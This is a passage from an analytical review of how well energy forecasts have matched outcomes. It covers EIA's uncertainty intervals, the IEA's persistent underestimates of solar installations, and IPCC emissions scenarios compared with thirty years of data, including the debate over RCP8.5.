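The normal distribution with the standard deviation of past errors ranked first on 9 of the 18 quantities. The shifted errors ranked first on 4, the distribution using past changes in the quantity itself on 3, and the unshifted errors on 2. The differences between the top methods were often small. For natural gas consumption, the two normal distributions were only 0.2% apart.

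Kaack and colleagues report that the normal distribution based on past errors did significantly better than the side cases on all 18 quantities. The caption to their summary chart has "almost all", but the appendix, which lists the exceptions for the other methods, agrees with the text. They also tried a more generous reading of the side cases, using a normal distribution with a standard deviation equal to the distance from the reference case to the furthest side case. The best method for each quantity still did significantly better, except for petroleum consumption, where the confidence was only 74%.

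On average, only 13.7% of outcomes fell between the lowest and highest cases. If the outcome and two cases were exchangeable random draws, the outcome would fall between those cases a third of the time. The side cases are only sensitivity tests, but Kaack and colleagues quote the 2017 outlook, in which the agency presents them as its way of addressing uncertainty in its projections. A reader who relied on them for that purpose would have badly underestimated how far outcomes could stray from the projections.

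The reference case also did poorly, with a larger average error than a forecast of no change from the latest value on 10 of the 18 quantities. Kaack and colleagues call the no-change forecast's performance surprisingly good and think it probably reflects the particular decade, when several trends changed and electricity sales went flat. A straight line through the last seven years significantly beat the reference case on eight quantities, but they chose seven years because it worked best on the test data, so the comparison overstates the straight line's accuracy.

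Correcting for past bias mostly made EIA's projections less accurate. If EIA had overestimated a quantity in the training years, lowering its later projections by the typical error improved them only for coal production and household energy use. The size of past errors was a better guide to later errors than their direction, which is why the unshifted errors did so badly overall.

The significance levels call for caution because the test covers only eleven outlooks, with at most eleven outcomes at any horizon and only five at nine years. Successive outlooks share many of the same errors, and the same recession and shale boom affected all 18 quantities. The team resampled the scores as if they were independent, assuming that the correlation was negligible, which seems optimistic because the errors are strongly correlated at longer horizons. But with coverage as low as 14%, a stricter test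 would probably still rank past errors above side cases.

The test also shows only that distributions based on past errors did better than the side cases, which were a weak competitor. A better score does not by itself prove that an 80% interval contains 80% of outcomes. Kaack and colleagues accept that a normal distribution may give too little probability to extreme errors, and cite Shlyakhter and colleagues on how frequent these are in energy forecasting. A distribution that uses the past errors directly cannot extend beyond the largest error on record.

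### Whether past errors resemble future ones

All the methods that use past errors assume that EIA will be about as wrong in future as it was before. Kaack and colleagues consider this unlikely to be strictly true, because EIA keeps changing its model, and technology, markets and regulations change as well. They therefore tested the methods on years that had not been used to build them, during a period when the energy system changed a great deal, and the methods still beat the side cases. They accept that this can't guarantee the same result in future, and recommend a normal distribution in the absence of better information. Giving more weight to the past errors that seemed most relevant helped only in some cases.

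The test years were harder to project than the years before them. An error counts as extreme here if it falls outside the middle 95% of all errors for its quantity and range of horizons. Extreme errors were more frequent in 2005 to 2014 than in the previous decade for 15 of 17 major US energy and economic quantities. For ten of them, including total energy use and electricity sales, every extreme overestimate since 1985 occurred between 2005 and 2014. Because the training data came from years that were easier to project, intervals based on them were probably too narrow for some quantities, though they still did better than the side cases.

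EIA adopted part of the method in its 2022 review, where it lists the standard deviation of its errors at each horizon and credits Kaack and colleagues. Comparing EIA's figures with theirs gives a rough check on how stable the errors are. The table uses a ten-year horizon, with logarithmic errors for the two prices, both in nominal dollars.

| Quantity | Kaack and colleagues, outlooks of 1982–2016 | EIA, outlooks of 1994–2022 |
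|---|---|---|
| Electricity sales | 0.080 | 0.086 |
| Total energy consumption | 0.098 | 0.080 |
| Coal consumption | 0.190 | 0.413 |
| Coal price | 0.585 | 0.360 |
| Electricity price | 0.285 | 0.162 |

Errors for electricity sales and total energy were similar in the two periods. The standard deviation for coal consumption more than doubled because coal use fell much faster than EIA projected. The price errors shrank, probably because the later set omits the outlooks before 1994, which came from a long period when EIA kept overestimating coal prices. The two sets share most of their outlooks, so errors could differ more between entirely separate periods.

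An interval for coal consumption built from the 2016 figures would have been less than half as wide as one built from the 2022 figures. Past errors are still a much better starting point than the side cases, but when a fuel's market is changing quickly, an interval based on past errors is better treated as a minimum.

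## Solar and wind in the International Energy Agency's outlooks

The world installed about 50 gigawatts (GW) of solar panels in 2015 and more than 600 GW in 2025. For most of that decade, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected in its central scenario that annual installations would level off almost immediately, but they kept rising. Its wind projections were also too low, though by a smaller margin. Its projections of the world's total energy demand were much more accurate.

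### How the scenarios have changed

The IEA has renamed, dropped and restored its scenarios over the years, so anyone comparing editions has to match them up first.

| What governments do | Names in past editions | In the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the policies in force | Reference Scenario until 2009, then Current Policies; dropped after 2019 | Current Policies, restored in 2025 |
| Also carry out announced plans | New Policies from 2010, Stated Policies from 2019 | Stated Policies |
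| Meet all their climate pledges | Announced Pledges from 2021 | Not a main scenario |
| Do whatever a climate target requires | 450 Scenario, Sustainable Development from 2017, Net Zero Emissions by 2050 from 2021 | Net Zero Emissions by 2050 |

Critics usually check New Policies or its successor, Stated Policies, because it is the central scenario. According to Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, it differs from Current Policies mainly in how it treats policies that expire. Under Current Policies, a subsidy ends when the law behind it expires, while under New Policies governments renew it. The goal-seeking scenarios have become stricter. According to the IEA's *Key themes of WEO 2021* (2021), the world reaches net zero emissions by 2070 in the Sustainable Development Scenario and by 2050 in the scenario that replaced it.

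The 2025 edition, which brought back the Current Policies scenario, was the first since the US government criticized the agency's oil forecasts, according to *Renewables outpace fossil fuels despite US policy shift* (Thomet and Hours, 2025). The timing alone doesn't show why the scenario returned. RMI's *Five Takeaways from the Latest Global Energy Analysis* describes that edition's range of scenarios as the widest ever. For solar, the restored scenario extends the range downward. In the 2026 edition, solar panels generate 8,347 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2035 under current policies and 9,381 TWh under stated policies, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026). Earlier outcomes were above the top of the range, so a lower bottom would not have included them.

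The 2026 edition also has an Additional Response Case, in which governments react more strongly to that year's oil and gas crisis. Down To Earth reports that heat pump sales in energy-importing regions are 50% higher in 2035 in this case than under stated policies, and electric vehicle sales are about 10% higher.

### Thirty years of outlooks

Gabriel Lopez and colleagues at LUT University in Finland examined every outlook from 1993 to 2022 in *Paving the way towards a sustainable future or lagging behind?* (2025). Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer summarize the results in pv magazine's *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025). The IEA's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but its projections of renewable electricity, especially solar, were mostly too low.

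These two results are compatible because solar was too small to affect the total much. An agency could be wrong about solar by a factor of ten and still be close on total demand. Even in 2025, solar supplied only about 8% of the world's electricity, and electricity made up less than a quarter of final energy use.

Even the most ambitious scenarios had surprisingly little solar. The highest capacity in any of these editions is in the 2022 net-zero scenario, where annual additions peak at 657 GW in 2040. According to pv magazine, the world installed 593 GW in 2024, sixteen years earlier and only 10% below that peak. This doesn't count as a miss, since 2040 outcomes aren't known yet, but the market nearly reached the scenario's peak rate without the worldwide effort to eliminate emissions that the scenario assumes.

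The LUT team also objects that the same scenario has 15.5 terawatts (TW, or thousand GW) of solar in 2050, while the university's own modelling gives 63.4 TW. They attribute the difference partly to the IEA's assumptions about storage and fuels made with electricity, which limit how much solar power the system can use. They may well be right, but comparing two projections doesn't test the agency's record. Breyer has been one of the IEA's most persistent critics since 2015 and has chaired the Energy Watch Group, which has campaigned on the subject, so his successive studies are not independent checks on each other.

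### How far solar went past the scenarios

In one of those earlier studies, Metayer, Breyer and Fell (2015) advised governments to plan for far more renewable power than the outlooks showed, to avoid stranding investments in conventional plants. According to pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*, the study noted that the IEA's 2010 outlook projected 180 GW of solar worldwide in 2024, a total the world reached in January 2015. In 2024 alone, the world installed more than three times that amount.

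*Predicting Solar*, by the pseudonymous blogger Cremieux, puts additions in 2025 at 634 GW, which can be compared with the projections in later editions. The ratios are approximate because the projections in the table are averages, end points or peaks, not values for 2025.

| Edition | Scenario | Projected solar additions, GW a year | Additions in 2025 divided by the projection |
|---|---|---|---|
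| 2015 | New Policies | 34 (average to 2040) | 19 |
| 2018 | New Policies | About 100, falling to 90 by 2035 | 6 to 7 |
| 2018 | Sustainable Development | About 200 by 2040 | 3 |
| 2022 | Net Zero Emissions by 2050 | 657 (peak, in 2040) | 0.97 |
| 2025 | Current Policies | 540 (average to 2035) | 1.2 |

The 2018 edition is the most useful here because its whole range is known, at least roughly. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) shows annual installations declining to 90 GW under New Policies. Koomey found that annual installations in 2040 were about twice as high in the goal-seeking Sustainable Development Scenario, which puts the top of the range near 200 GW. Seven years after publication, the world was installing about three times that much each year, a difference of over 400 GW.

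The figures for actual solar additions are uncertain. TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* puts 2024 additions at around 540 GW, while the LUT team counts 593 GW. Analysts can rate a solar farm by its panels' direct-current capacity or by the smaller alternating-current capacity it feeds into the grid, which may explain some of the difference. The figure for 2025 is consistent with the lower count. pv magazine's *Global solar installations face first annual decline in eight years* (2026) cites an estimate by the analytics firm GlobalData that additions rose 17.5% in 2025, and a 17.5% rise from 540 GW gives 634 GW.

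Official statistics also miss some panels. In 2025, African countries imported about 26 GW of solar equipment but reported installing about 10 GW, according to Mail & Guardian's *Global energy crisis sharpens Africa's push for electricity access* (2026). Some of the rest was in warehouses or on its way to other countries. Even if African countries had installed all of it, world additions would have been only about 2.5% higher, and leaving it out would make the old projections look slightly more accurate than they were.

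Wind is a useful contrast to solar because the IEA projected both using the same models and policies. Breyer (2015), in *Why does the IEA keep underestimating solar and wind?*, calculated that the New Policies scenario implied about 40 GW of new wind power and 34 GW of new solar a year. The world had installed about 51 GW of wind in 2014, and Breyer expected at least 50 GW of solar in 2015. Against those figures, the projections started about a fifth too low for wind and about a third too low for solar.

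The IEA's solar and wind forecasts diverged after the 2015 edition. Solarserver's *IEA erwartet Zubau der Photovoltaik bis 2031 um 3.600 Gigawatt* (2026) reports that the IEA now expects almost 4,800 GW of new renewable capacity between 2026 and 2031, about 3,600 GW of it solar. Solar would average about 600 GW a year, nearly eighteen times the rate Breyer found in the 2015 edition. Wind would average at most 200 GW a year, or five times its 2015 rate.

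Breyer's averages may slightly overstate how far the IEA's scenario fell short. For the same scenario, pv magazine's *IEA talks energy transition but still low balls future growth* (2015) gives 144 GW a year for all renewables, nearly twice his solar and wind figures combined. Hydropower and biomass are unlikely to account for the whole difference, so his averages probably leave out replacements for worn-out plants. But 144 GW a year was also far too low. The IEA's latest forecast for renewable additions is almost 60% above those of the previous six years, which implies that the world added about 500 GW a year from 2020 to 2025.

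### Why the lines were flat

Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, drew the chart that made these misses famous. It shows actual solar additions rising steeply, while nearly all the projections from successive outlooks are flat or falling. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why does the IEA always underestimate solar energys rapid growth* (2017) quotes his finding that in every outlook since 2002 the IEA had assumed that the sector "would hardly grow or even contract". Each year the agency raised its starting point to match the latest data, then held additions near the new level.

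A better starting point doesn't fix this kind of error. If additions grow at a rate g and the agency holds them constant, then after h years

actual additions ÷ projected additions = (1 + g)^h.

Additions grew from about 50 GW in 2015 to 634 GW in 2025, or 29% a year. At that rate, a projection that holds additions flat is too low by a factor of 1.3 after one year, 3.6 after five and nearly 13 after ten. Updating the starting figure removes the gap, but it grows back at the same rate because the new projection still assumes no growth. The long run of misses is therefore closer to one repeated mistake than to many independent ones.

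Some starting points were also out of date. In *IEA creates misleading future scenarios for solar power generation*, Energy Watch Group complains that the 2015 outlook left out the solar market's growth in 2014 and the record additions expected in 2015.

To check Hoekstra's chart, Koomey had a colleague plot solar additions in all three scenarios of the IEA's 2017 and 2018 outlooks. Renewing expired policies nearly doubled annual installations by 2040 in the 2017 outlook and raised them by about half in the 2018 outlook. Moving from the New Policies scenario to the Sustainable Development scenario roughly doubled them in both outlooks. Koomey concludes that the IEA treated policy as the main, and perhaps the only, reason people install solar panels.

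He finds two contradictions in that view. First, if policy had caused the rapid growth of the previous decade, keeping the same policies should have allowed the growth to continue. Second, the flat scenario implies that panels get much cheaper but people don't buy more of them each year. Panel costs fall by 20% to 25% each time cumulative production doubles. If the world starts with 500 GW of panels, about what it had at the end of 2018, and adds 100 GW a year for twenty years, it ends up with 2,500 GW. That is 2.3 doublings, so the cost falls by 40% to 49%.

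That could happen. Solar farms in one region all produce at midday, so each new one earns less for its electricity unless the grid gains storage or new customers. Koomey suspects that the IEA's model limited the share of solar and wind to represent such problems, but he can't see why the limits would take effect in the first year of every projection. In the 1990s, he and his colleagues found similar limits in EIA's National Energy Modeling System, where three layers of arbitrary constraints held back wind power even in scenarios with high carbon taxes.

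The IEA's cost data may also have been wrong. A solar executive wrote in the trade magazine PES that the IEA assumed solar electricity in the United States and Europe cost 23 to 24 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2012, and estimated that the agency's cost assumptions were two to three times market prices. The executive also cited an average American contract price below 6 cents in 2013, but tax credits lowered that price, so it understates the full cost. These explanations could all be true, and the published criticism doesn't establish how much each contributed.

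### Scenarios and market forecasts

The IEA's standard reply, repeated in IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025), is that none of its scenarios is a forecast. If Stated Policies shows what follows from today's plans, and governments then adopt stronger ones, higher solar additions don't prove the scenario wrong. (AEI's *Hits and misses* (2025) accepts that such scenarios aren't forecasts but argues that they have to be plausible to be useful.)

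Stronger policy can explain some of the gap. It is a weaker explanation for the 2018 edition, because the Sustainable Development Scenario already assumed much more aggressive policies and still had only about a third of the additions of 2025. The IEA could fairly reply that the scenario described only one route to its target, which relied more on other technologies. That wouldn't explain why a low-emissions scenario would include so little of a technology that turned out to be so cheap.

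The IEA also publishes market forecasts of what it expects to happen in renewable power over about the next five years. These allow a more direct test of whether the flat lines came only from holding policy constant. If they did, the forecasts should have been much closer to the outcome.

The agency's medium-term forecasts were also low, at least in the cases on record. In 2016 the agency raised its forecast by 13%. The Energy Watch Group calculated that even the new figures implied that wind installations peaked in 2015 and solar installations in 2016, according to pv magazine's *IEA still low balling solar growth says Energy Watch Group*. Installations of all renewables instead rose from 153 GW in 2015 to 280 GW in 2020.

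*'Exceptional new normal'* (Evans, 2021) reports that in May 2021 the IEA forecast nearly 40% more renewable growth for that year than it had twelve months before, and that it had raised its forecast for wind and solar by 25% in only six months. The earlier forecast dates from the first months of the pandemic, when many forecasts of all kinds were too low, so this may be an unusually bad example. Cremieux reports that a simple rule combining the year's installations so far with the recent trend had half the error of the agency's solar forecasts, though the rule was still off by 21% on average.

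The agency's 2026 forecast is similar to the central scenario of its 2026 outlook. The agency expects 3,600 GW of renewable additions from 2026 to 2031, or 600 GW a year, and Cremieux reads about 600 GW a year until 2040 from the scenario. Cremieux gives the forecast for 2026 alone as 547 GW, which leaves an average of about 610 GW a year for the following five years, slightly below the level of 2025. The six-year total is still almost 60% higher than in the previous six years, because additions were much smaller at the start of that period.

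The IEA doesn't build its scenarios as forecasts, but this only weakly explains why they underestimated solar. The agency's actual expectations were also too low, and they now follow nearly the same path as the scenarios.

### Whether the newest editions are still too low

Newspaper reports of the outlook make the flat line in annual additions harder to see. In the 2026 edition, solar output under stated policies more than triples, from 2,723 TWh in 2025 to 9,381 TWh in 2035, an average increase of 666 TWh a year. A gigawatt of panels generates roughly 1.1 TWh a year, so output can grow this quickly even if annual additions stay flat at about 600 GW.

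In the 2025 edition's Current Policies Scenario, additions average 540 GW a year to 2035. The world installed 634 GW in 2025, 17% more. By the usual standard, the edition was already low when it appeared, but this scenario was its slowest, and one year is a poor test of a ten-year average. The gap is also small compared with the errors in the 2015 and 2018 editions.

China connected 111 GW of solar in the first nine months of 2026, 54% less than in the same months of 2025, when developers were hurrying to finish projects before a change in how the government prices solar power. GlobalData expects the first fall in world additions since 2018 and attributes most of it to that change, with smaller effects from US policy and a slowdown in Pakistan. Cremieux estimates world additions of 515 GW for the full year, not far below the IEA's 547 GW. Extending the past trend would have given 772 GW,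 so a flat projection was more accurate this time. If additions are between 515 and 547 GW, a projection of 600 GW will have been 10% to 17% too high.

The agency has also lowered some projections in response to policy. IISD's *Five Lessons From the IEA's 2025 World Energy Outlook* (2025) reports that the 2025 edition cut projected US renewable capacity in 2035 by 30% from the year before, after the government removed tax credits. The global outlook for solar has weakened too. In the 2024 edition, solar became the world's largest source of electricity by 2033, according to Evans and Viisainen's *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030* (2024). In the 2026 edition, it is only 3% ahead of coal in 2035, and under current policies it is still behind.

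By contrast, projected solar generation in 2050 has risen in the net-zero scenario. It is almost 32,000 TWh in the 2026 edition, according to Révolution Énergétique's *Le monde ne se décarbone pas assez vite* (2026), compared with about 27,000 TWh in the 2022 edition.

Down To Earth's *Global energy storage additions to reach 1,500 GWh by 2035* (2026) reports that the research firm InfoLink now also expects a plateau, with additions of around 700 GW a year over the next decade, measured in direct current. Cremieux expects growth to resume, with 780 to 940 GW in 2030, but gives a one-in-five chance that additions that year will be no higher than the IEA's 600 GW. Those odds are rough, since they come from a blog post written under a one-hour limit, but they reflect a real change since 2018. A flat projection then required the market to stop growing just as panels were getting cheaper. By 2026,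 the largest market had shrunk, and about 90% of Chinese panel makers were losing money at the prices they were charging.

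## Global carbon dioxide emissions against four generations of climate scenarios

Scenarios of global carbon dioxide emissions have a much better record than the IEA's projections of solar power, which were far too low. Emissions from fossil fuels and from industrial processes such as cement making grew by an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2018. Pedersen and colleagues compared these emissions with the four generations of scenarios used in the IPCC's reports and found that they fell within the range of every generation except the first.

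### The four generations

The first set, SA90, appeared with the IPCC's first assessment report in 1990. It has a baseline, a low-emissions scenario and two scenarios in which governments adopt policies to control emissions. IS92 followed in 1992, and in 2000 the IPCC published a much larger set in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES). Researchers outside the IPCC built the fourth generation in two parts. The Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) trace the build-up of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, while the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) describe how populations, economies and energy systems might develop.

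| Set | Year | Scenarios | What distinguishes them | New climate policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA90 | 1990 | 4 | Energy mix and efficiency | In two of the four |
| IS92 | 1992 | 6 | Population, income and fossil fuel resources | None |
| SRES | 2000 | 40, with 6 in common use | Global or regional outlook, economic or environmental priorities | None |
| RCP | 2011 | 4 | Warming effect in 2100 | Not tied to particular policies |
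| SSP | 2017 | 5 baselines, plus mitigation scenarios | Population, economic growth, energy supply and demand | None in the baselines |

Six modelling teams turned the SRES storylines into numbers. Societies put economic growth first in the scenarios marked A, and social and environmental goals first in those marked B. The number 1 stands for a globalizing world and 2 for a regional one. The A1 family has three versions with different energy technologies: A1FI relies heavily on fossil fuels, A1T largely replaces them, and A1B lies in between.

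The IPCC's mandates for IS92 and SRES excluded new climate policies, so almost all the scenarios in this comparison are exploratory. The main exceptions are the two SA90 policy scenarios. IS92 and SRES still include scenarios in which cleaner technology or other environmental policies keep emissions low.

The IPCC describes the SRES scenarios as generally covering the full range of emissions consistent with their storylines and with the driving forces found in the literature. But the scenarios are not a balanced sample. Van Vuuren and O'Neill (2006) point out in *The consistency of IPCC's SRES scenarios to recent literature and recent projections* that the four families include fast economic growth more often than slow, high energy use more often than low, and low population growth more often than high.

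IS92, SRES and the SSP baselines also have only five or six scenarios each in common use, so the outcome would fall outside a set's range about three times in ten by chance alone. If the sets were independent random draws, all three would contain the outcome only about a third of the time. They aren't, because they cover many of the same years and include extreme cases by design. Still, containing the outcome all three times is no worse than sound scenario sets should achieve.

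### Thirty years of emissions

From 1999 to 2012, emissions grew quickly, along a path between the medium-high and high scenarios. From 2013 to 2016 they grew by less than 1% a year, which brought them back to the centre of the scenario ranges. Pedersen and colleagues note that this slowdown, unlike earlier ones, did not coincide with a financial crisis. They suggest climate policy, cheaper renewables and the spread of fracking as possible causes. Growth was also low in 2019, at 0.6%, and Pedersen and colleagues expected the pandemic to bring average growth for 1990 to 2020 down to about 1.5% a year.

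Emissions rose slightly above the range of the first generation, SA90, after 2000 because it had no high-emissions scenario. In its highest scenario, emissions grow by 1.7% a year from 1985 to 2020. The actual rate was 1.8%, a difference that adds up to only about 3% or 4% over 35 years. The range looks wide because its lower part comes from the two policy scenarios. Without them, SA90 has just two scenarios. If those two and the actual outcome were random draws from the same distribution, the outcome would fall outside their range two times out of three. The ranges of the later sets extend higher.

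It is most impressive that emissions fell inside the IS92 range, because those scenarios came out 26 years before the last outcome in the comparison, against 18 years for SRES. The SSPs are a much weaker test. Their numbers start in 2005, but their main overview came out in 2017, when most of the years in the comparison were already over.

The fact that emissions have fallen inside the scenario ranges so far is also weak evidence about the rest of the century. The world emitted about 6 gigatonnes of carbon (GtC) in 1990, where one GtC corresponds to 3.67 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Emissions then grew by 1.7% a year, and by 2018 they were about 60% above their 1990 level, or close to 10 GtC. By 2100, annual emissions are 3 to 7 GtC in the global-sustainability scenarios and 30 to 35 GtC in the fossil-fuelled rapid-growth ones. Scenarios that differ by a factor of ten in 2100 can all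 look reasonable when compared with emissions in 2018.

### Misses beneath the global total

Two regional errors partly cancelled each other in the global figure. Emissions in countries outside the OECD grew faster than in any IS92 or SRES scenario, while emissions in OECD countries grew more slowly than in any SRES scenario or SSP baseline. The table shows where actual growth fell relative to each range, according to Pedersen and colleagues.

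| Quantity | IS92 | SRES | SSP baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global emissions | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| OECD emissions | Low end | Below | Below |
| Non-OECD emissions | Above | Above | High end |
| Non-fossil energy | Below | At the bottom | Inside |

One possible reason for the regional misses is that factories moved. International rules assign emissions to the country where they occur, even if the goods are exported. The scenarios follow the same rules, but they explicitly modeled trade only in energy. When a steel plant closes in Europe and another opens in China, emissions move from Europe's total to China's, even if Europeans buy the same amount of steel. Americans and Europeans emit 1.3 and 1.4 tonnes more carbon dioxide per person, respectively, when emissions are counted by consumption instead of production.

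Pedersen and colleagues do not treat this as the main cause. The scenarios may indirectly include some shift of industry, because modellers calibrated them to past trends. Faster economic growth outside the OECD is another possible cause. Critics had long complained that scenario modelling had a northern perspective and too little expertise from developing countries. The comparison is consistent with that complaint but doesn't prove it.

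The regional misses matter little to a climate modeller, who can work with a good global total because carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever people emit it. But they would have misled a negotiator who used IS92 to judge how fast emissions would grow in developing countries.

The scenarios tended to overestimate growth in non-fossil energy, whereas the IEA underestimated growth in solar. In IS92, energy from nuclear, hydropower, biomass and other renewables grows by 2.8% to 4.9% a year between 1990 and 2020. The actual rate up to 2017 was 1.7%, at the bottom of the SRES range of 1.7% to 3.9%. Non-fossil supply grew by a little under 60% over those 27 years, while even the lowest IS92 rate would have more than doubled it. Nuclear power fell short of most scenarios, and for most of the period solar was too small to make up the difference. Fossil fuels supplied about 82%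 of the world's primary energy in both 1990 and 2017.

This comparison is less reliable than the one for emissions. Hydropower in 1990 is three times as high in IS92 as in the IEA's records, and nuclear power in most of the main SRES scenarios is about three times too low, apparently because of different accounting methods. Pedersen and colleagues did not convert these figures because they couldn't be sure what the original modellers had assumed. Comparing growth rates removes the difference in starting level for a single source, but hydropower still has too much weight in a total that includes it at three times the IEA's figure.

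### Population and economic growth

Pedersen and colleagues find that actual growth in global population, GDP and energy use compares well with the scenarios, except for population and GDP in the SSP baselines. Their account of those two exceptions is contradictory. They say population growth was above the baseline range, then below it in the next sentence, then above it again a few lines later. They say GDP growth was below the range in the main comparison, but inside it if the period starts in 1990.

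Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues (2020), in *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth*, compared growth from 2005 to 2017 with two groups of baselines, the SSPs and the much larger set from the IPCC's fifth assessment report (AR5). They describe the population projections as limited in range but quite accurate. Because even a tiny error can put population growth outside such a narrow range, it hardly matters whether growth fell above or below it.

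The GDP miss is larger, and its direction is clear. Burgess and colleagues found that GDP per person grew more slowly than in every SSP baseline, in every region. This also bears on a conflict in Pedersen and colleagues' regional results. In one place they put non-OECD growth below the SSP range and OECD growth above it, and in their conclusions they put them the other way round. If every baseline was too high everywhere, each version is right about one region and wrong about the other. (The two teams used different data and regional definitions, so this is a likely reading and not a proof.)

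### How short windows reversed the verdict

Before thirty years of data were available, researchers judged the scenarios on shorter periods and came to opposite conclusions. The first complaint was that the SRES scenarios were too high. In 2003, Ian Castles and David Henderson argued that SRES overstated economic growth in poor countries by converting incomes at market exchange rates. A dollar buys more in a poor country than in a rich one, so market rates make the income gap between them look bigger. If a scenario assumes that the gap closes, a bigger gap requires more growth, which seems to imply more emissions.

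This argument is flawed because market rates that understate a country's income also overstate its emissions per dollar of income. Switching to purchasing power, which adjusts for local prices, changes both numbers, and the changes largely offset each other. Van Vuuren and O'Neill reviewed studies and concluded that the choice would have at most a mild effect on energy use and emissions. Emissions outside the OECD actually grew faster than in SRES, the opposite of what the critics had feared.

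Van Vuuren and O'Neill also made the first systematic check of SRES against outcomes, for 1990 to 2000. SRES averaged the models' figures for 1990 and 2000 to give every scenario the same start, so it had no range for emissions in that decade. The check therefore compared one set of SRES numbers with several inventories, which differed from one another. The figures below are for fossil fuels and cement, in millions of tonnes of carbon.

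| Source | 1990 | 2000 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDIAC (US carbon dioxide data centre) | 6,126 | 6,611 | 8% |
| US Department of Energy, cement added | 6,092 | 6,703 | 10% |
| EDGAR (European emissions database) | 6,297 | 6,972 | 11% |
| IEA, cement added | 6,144 | 6,973 | 13% |
| SRES | 5,999 | 6,896 | 15% |

Carbon dioxide emissions grew faster from 1990 to 2000 in SRES than in any inventory, but SRES started from a lower 1990 figure, so its level in 2000 was within the inventories' range. Most of the excess growth came from Asia. In the late 1990s, modellers expected Chinese emissions to keep rising quickly, but growth appeared to slow as the economy cooled and the government closed small coal mines. Statisticians later revised Chinese coal use upwards, which removed part of the error. The largest error was in sulphur dioxide, a pollutant that cools the climate. Its emissions fell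 by 3% in SRES but actually fell by about 20%. During the SRES review, critics had complained that some of the sulphur scenarios were too low.

Van Vuuren and O'Neill saw no immediate need to replace SRES. A1 looked the most doubtful of its scenarios, because its emissions around 2010 were above the range of newer projections. Within a year, the concern was instead that scenario emissions were too low. Raupach, Marland and colleagues (2007), in *Global and regional drivers of accelerating CO2 emissions*, found that emissions growth had risen from 1.1% a year in 1990–1999 to 3.2% in 2000–2004. The later rate was higher than in A1FI, the most fossil-intensive SRES scenario, and the level of emissions was at the upper edge of the SRES range.

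They traced the cause with the Kaya identity, which breaks emissions down into four factors:

CO₂ emissions = population × GDP per person × energy per unit of GDP × CO₂ per unit of energy.

For small changes, the growth rates of the four factors add up to the growth rate of emissions. After 2000, population and income kept growing at about their earlier rates, but energy use per unit of economic output and carbon emissions per unit of energy stopped falling, so they no longer offset that growth. China contributed heavily, and developing countries as a whole accounted for 73% of the growth in emissions in 2004 but only 41% of emissions.

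Raupach and colleagues' figures are sound, but a five-year comparison is a weak test of scenarios built for a century. IPCC (2007) gives the SRES range for energy-related carbon dioxide as growth of 40% to 110% between 2000 and 2030, or 1.1% to 2.5% a year. Growth of 3.2% a year would be well above that range if it lasted thirty years. If it lasted five years and then returned to 1.7%, emissions would end up less than 8% higher than under constant 1.7% growth.

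A longer window would have given a different impression even in 2007. In the CDIAC inventory, emissions rose from about 6.1 GtC in 1990 to 7.9 GtC in 2005, an average of 1.7% a year across the slow 1990s and the faster years that followed. Pedersen and colleagues later found the same average for 1990 to 2018.

Critics still argued that the ranges were too low. Pedersen and colleagues recount that by 2013 researchers were asking whether even the top of the RCP range was high enough, but emissions growth slowed that year.

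Seven years later, Burgess and colleagues reversed the conclusion again. They found that from 2005 to 2017, energy-related emissions grew more slowly than in 83% of the AR5 baselines and 73% of the SSP baselines, mainly because GDP per person grew more slowly than projected. Leaving out the financial crisis years of 2008 and 2009 nearly eliminates the error in projected GDP growth per person in OECD countries but makes little difference in most other regions, so the crisis explains only part of the gap.

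Burgess and colleagues' paper appeared 13 days after Pedersen and colleagues' paper, and the titles and abstracts seem to disagree. Burgess and colleagues report that baselines were too high, while Pedersen and colleagues report a good match with the medium scenarios. But Burgess and colleagues started in 2005, in the middle of the boom, and looked only at the newest baselines. They also asked how many scenarios were above the outcome, not whether the outcome was inside the range. It was inside, near the low end, and Pedersen and colleagues say the same about the SSP baselines for growth since 2010. An outcome inside the range can still reveal a bias if most of the range is on one side of it.

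The longer comparison is a better test of whether the ranges were wide enough, but the shorter one is more useful for choosing a baseline today because it covers the scenarios now in use and shows which assumption was wrong. Burgess and colleagues also asked whether the economy could still catch up with the baselines. If growth per person fell short by 0.6 percentage points a year from 2005 to 2020, catching up by 2040 would take 0.45 points a year on top of the growth already in the scenario, because the economy would have twenty years to make up a fifteen-year shortfall. Catching up by 2100 would take only about 0.11 points a year. They consider catching up by 2040 unlikely, and argue that ageing populations, debt and future crises make even 2100 doubtful.

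### The dispute over RCP8.5

The argument over high baselines centres on RCP8.5, the highest of the four RCPs. The number in each name is the scenario's radiative forcing in 2100, the extra energy the climate system takes in because of human activity, in watts per square metre. The other three are RCP2.6, RCP4.5 and RCP6.0. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, notes that a sizeable share of recent research on climate impacts used RCP8.5, and that people often called it "business as usual". Critics objected to its high emissions and particularly to its dramatic expansion of coal.

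SA90 had a business-as-usual scenario, but delegates at IPCC sessions criticized it, and the IPCC officially dropped the term for later scenario sets. Users kept looking for a business-as-usual scenario. According to Burgess and colleagues, the 2018 US National Climate Assessment and a 2019 IPCC report on the oceans avoided the phrase but used RCP8.5 as a reference scenario.

In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued against using RCP8.5 as a business-as-usual baseline. As Burgess and colleagues summarize their case, fossil emissions were already below the RCP8.5 path, and the gap would widen if the world followed the IEA's Current Policies Scenario. They considered RCP4.5 or RCP6.0 a more realistic baseline, with warming of about 3°C by 2100. Burgess and colleagues checked several energy outlooks and found that projected emissions would be below the entire range of AR5 and SSP baselines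 by 2040. A main reason was that the IEA projected less growth in coal.

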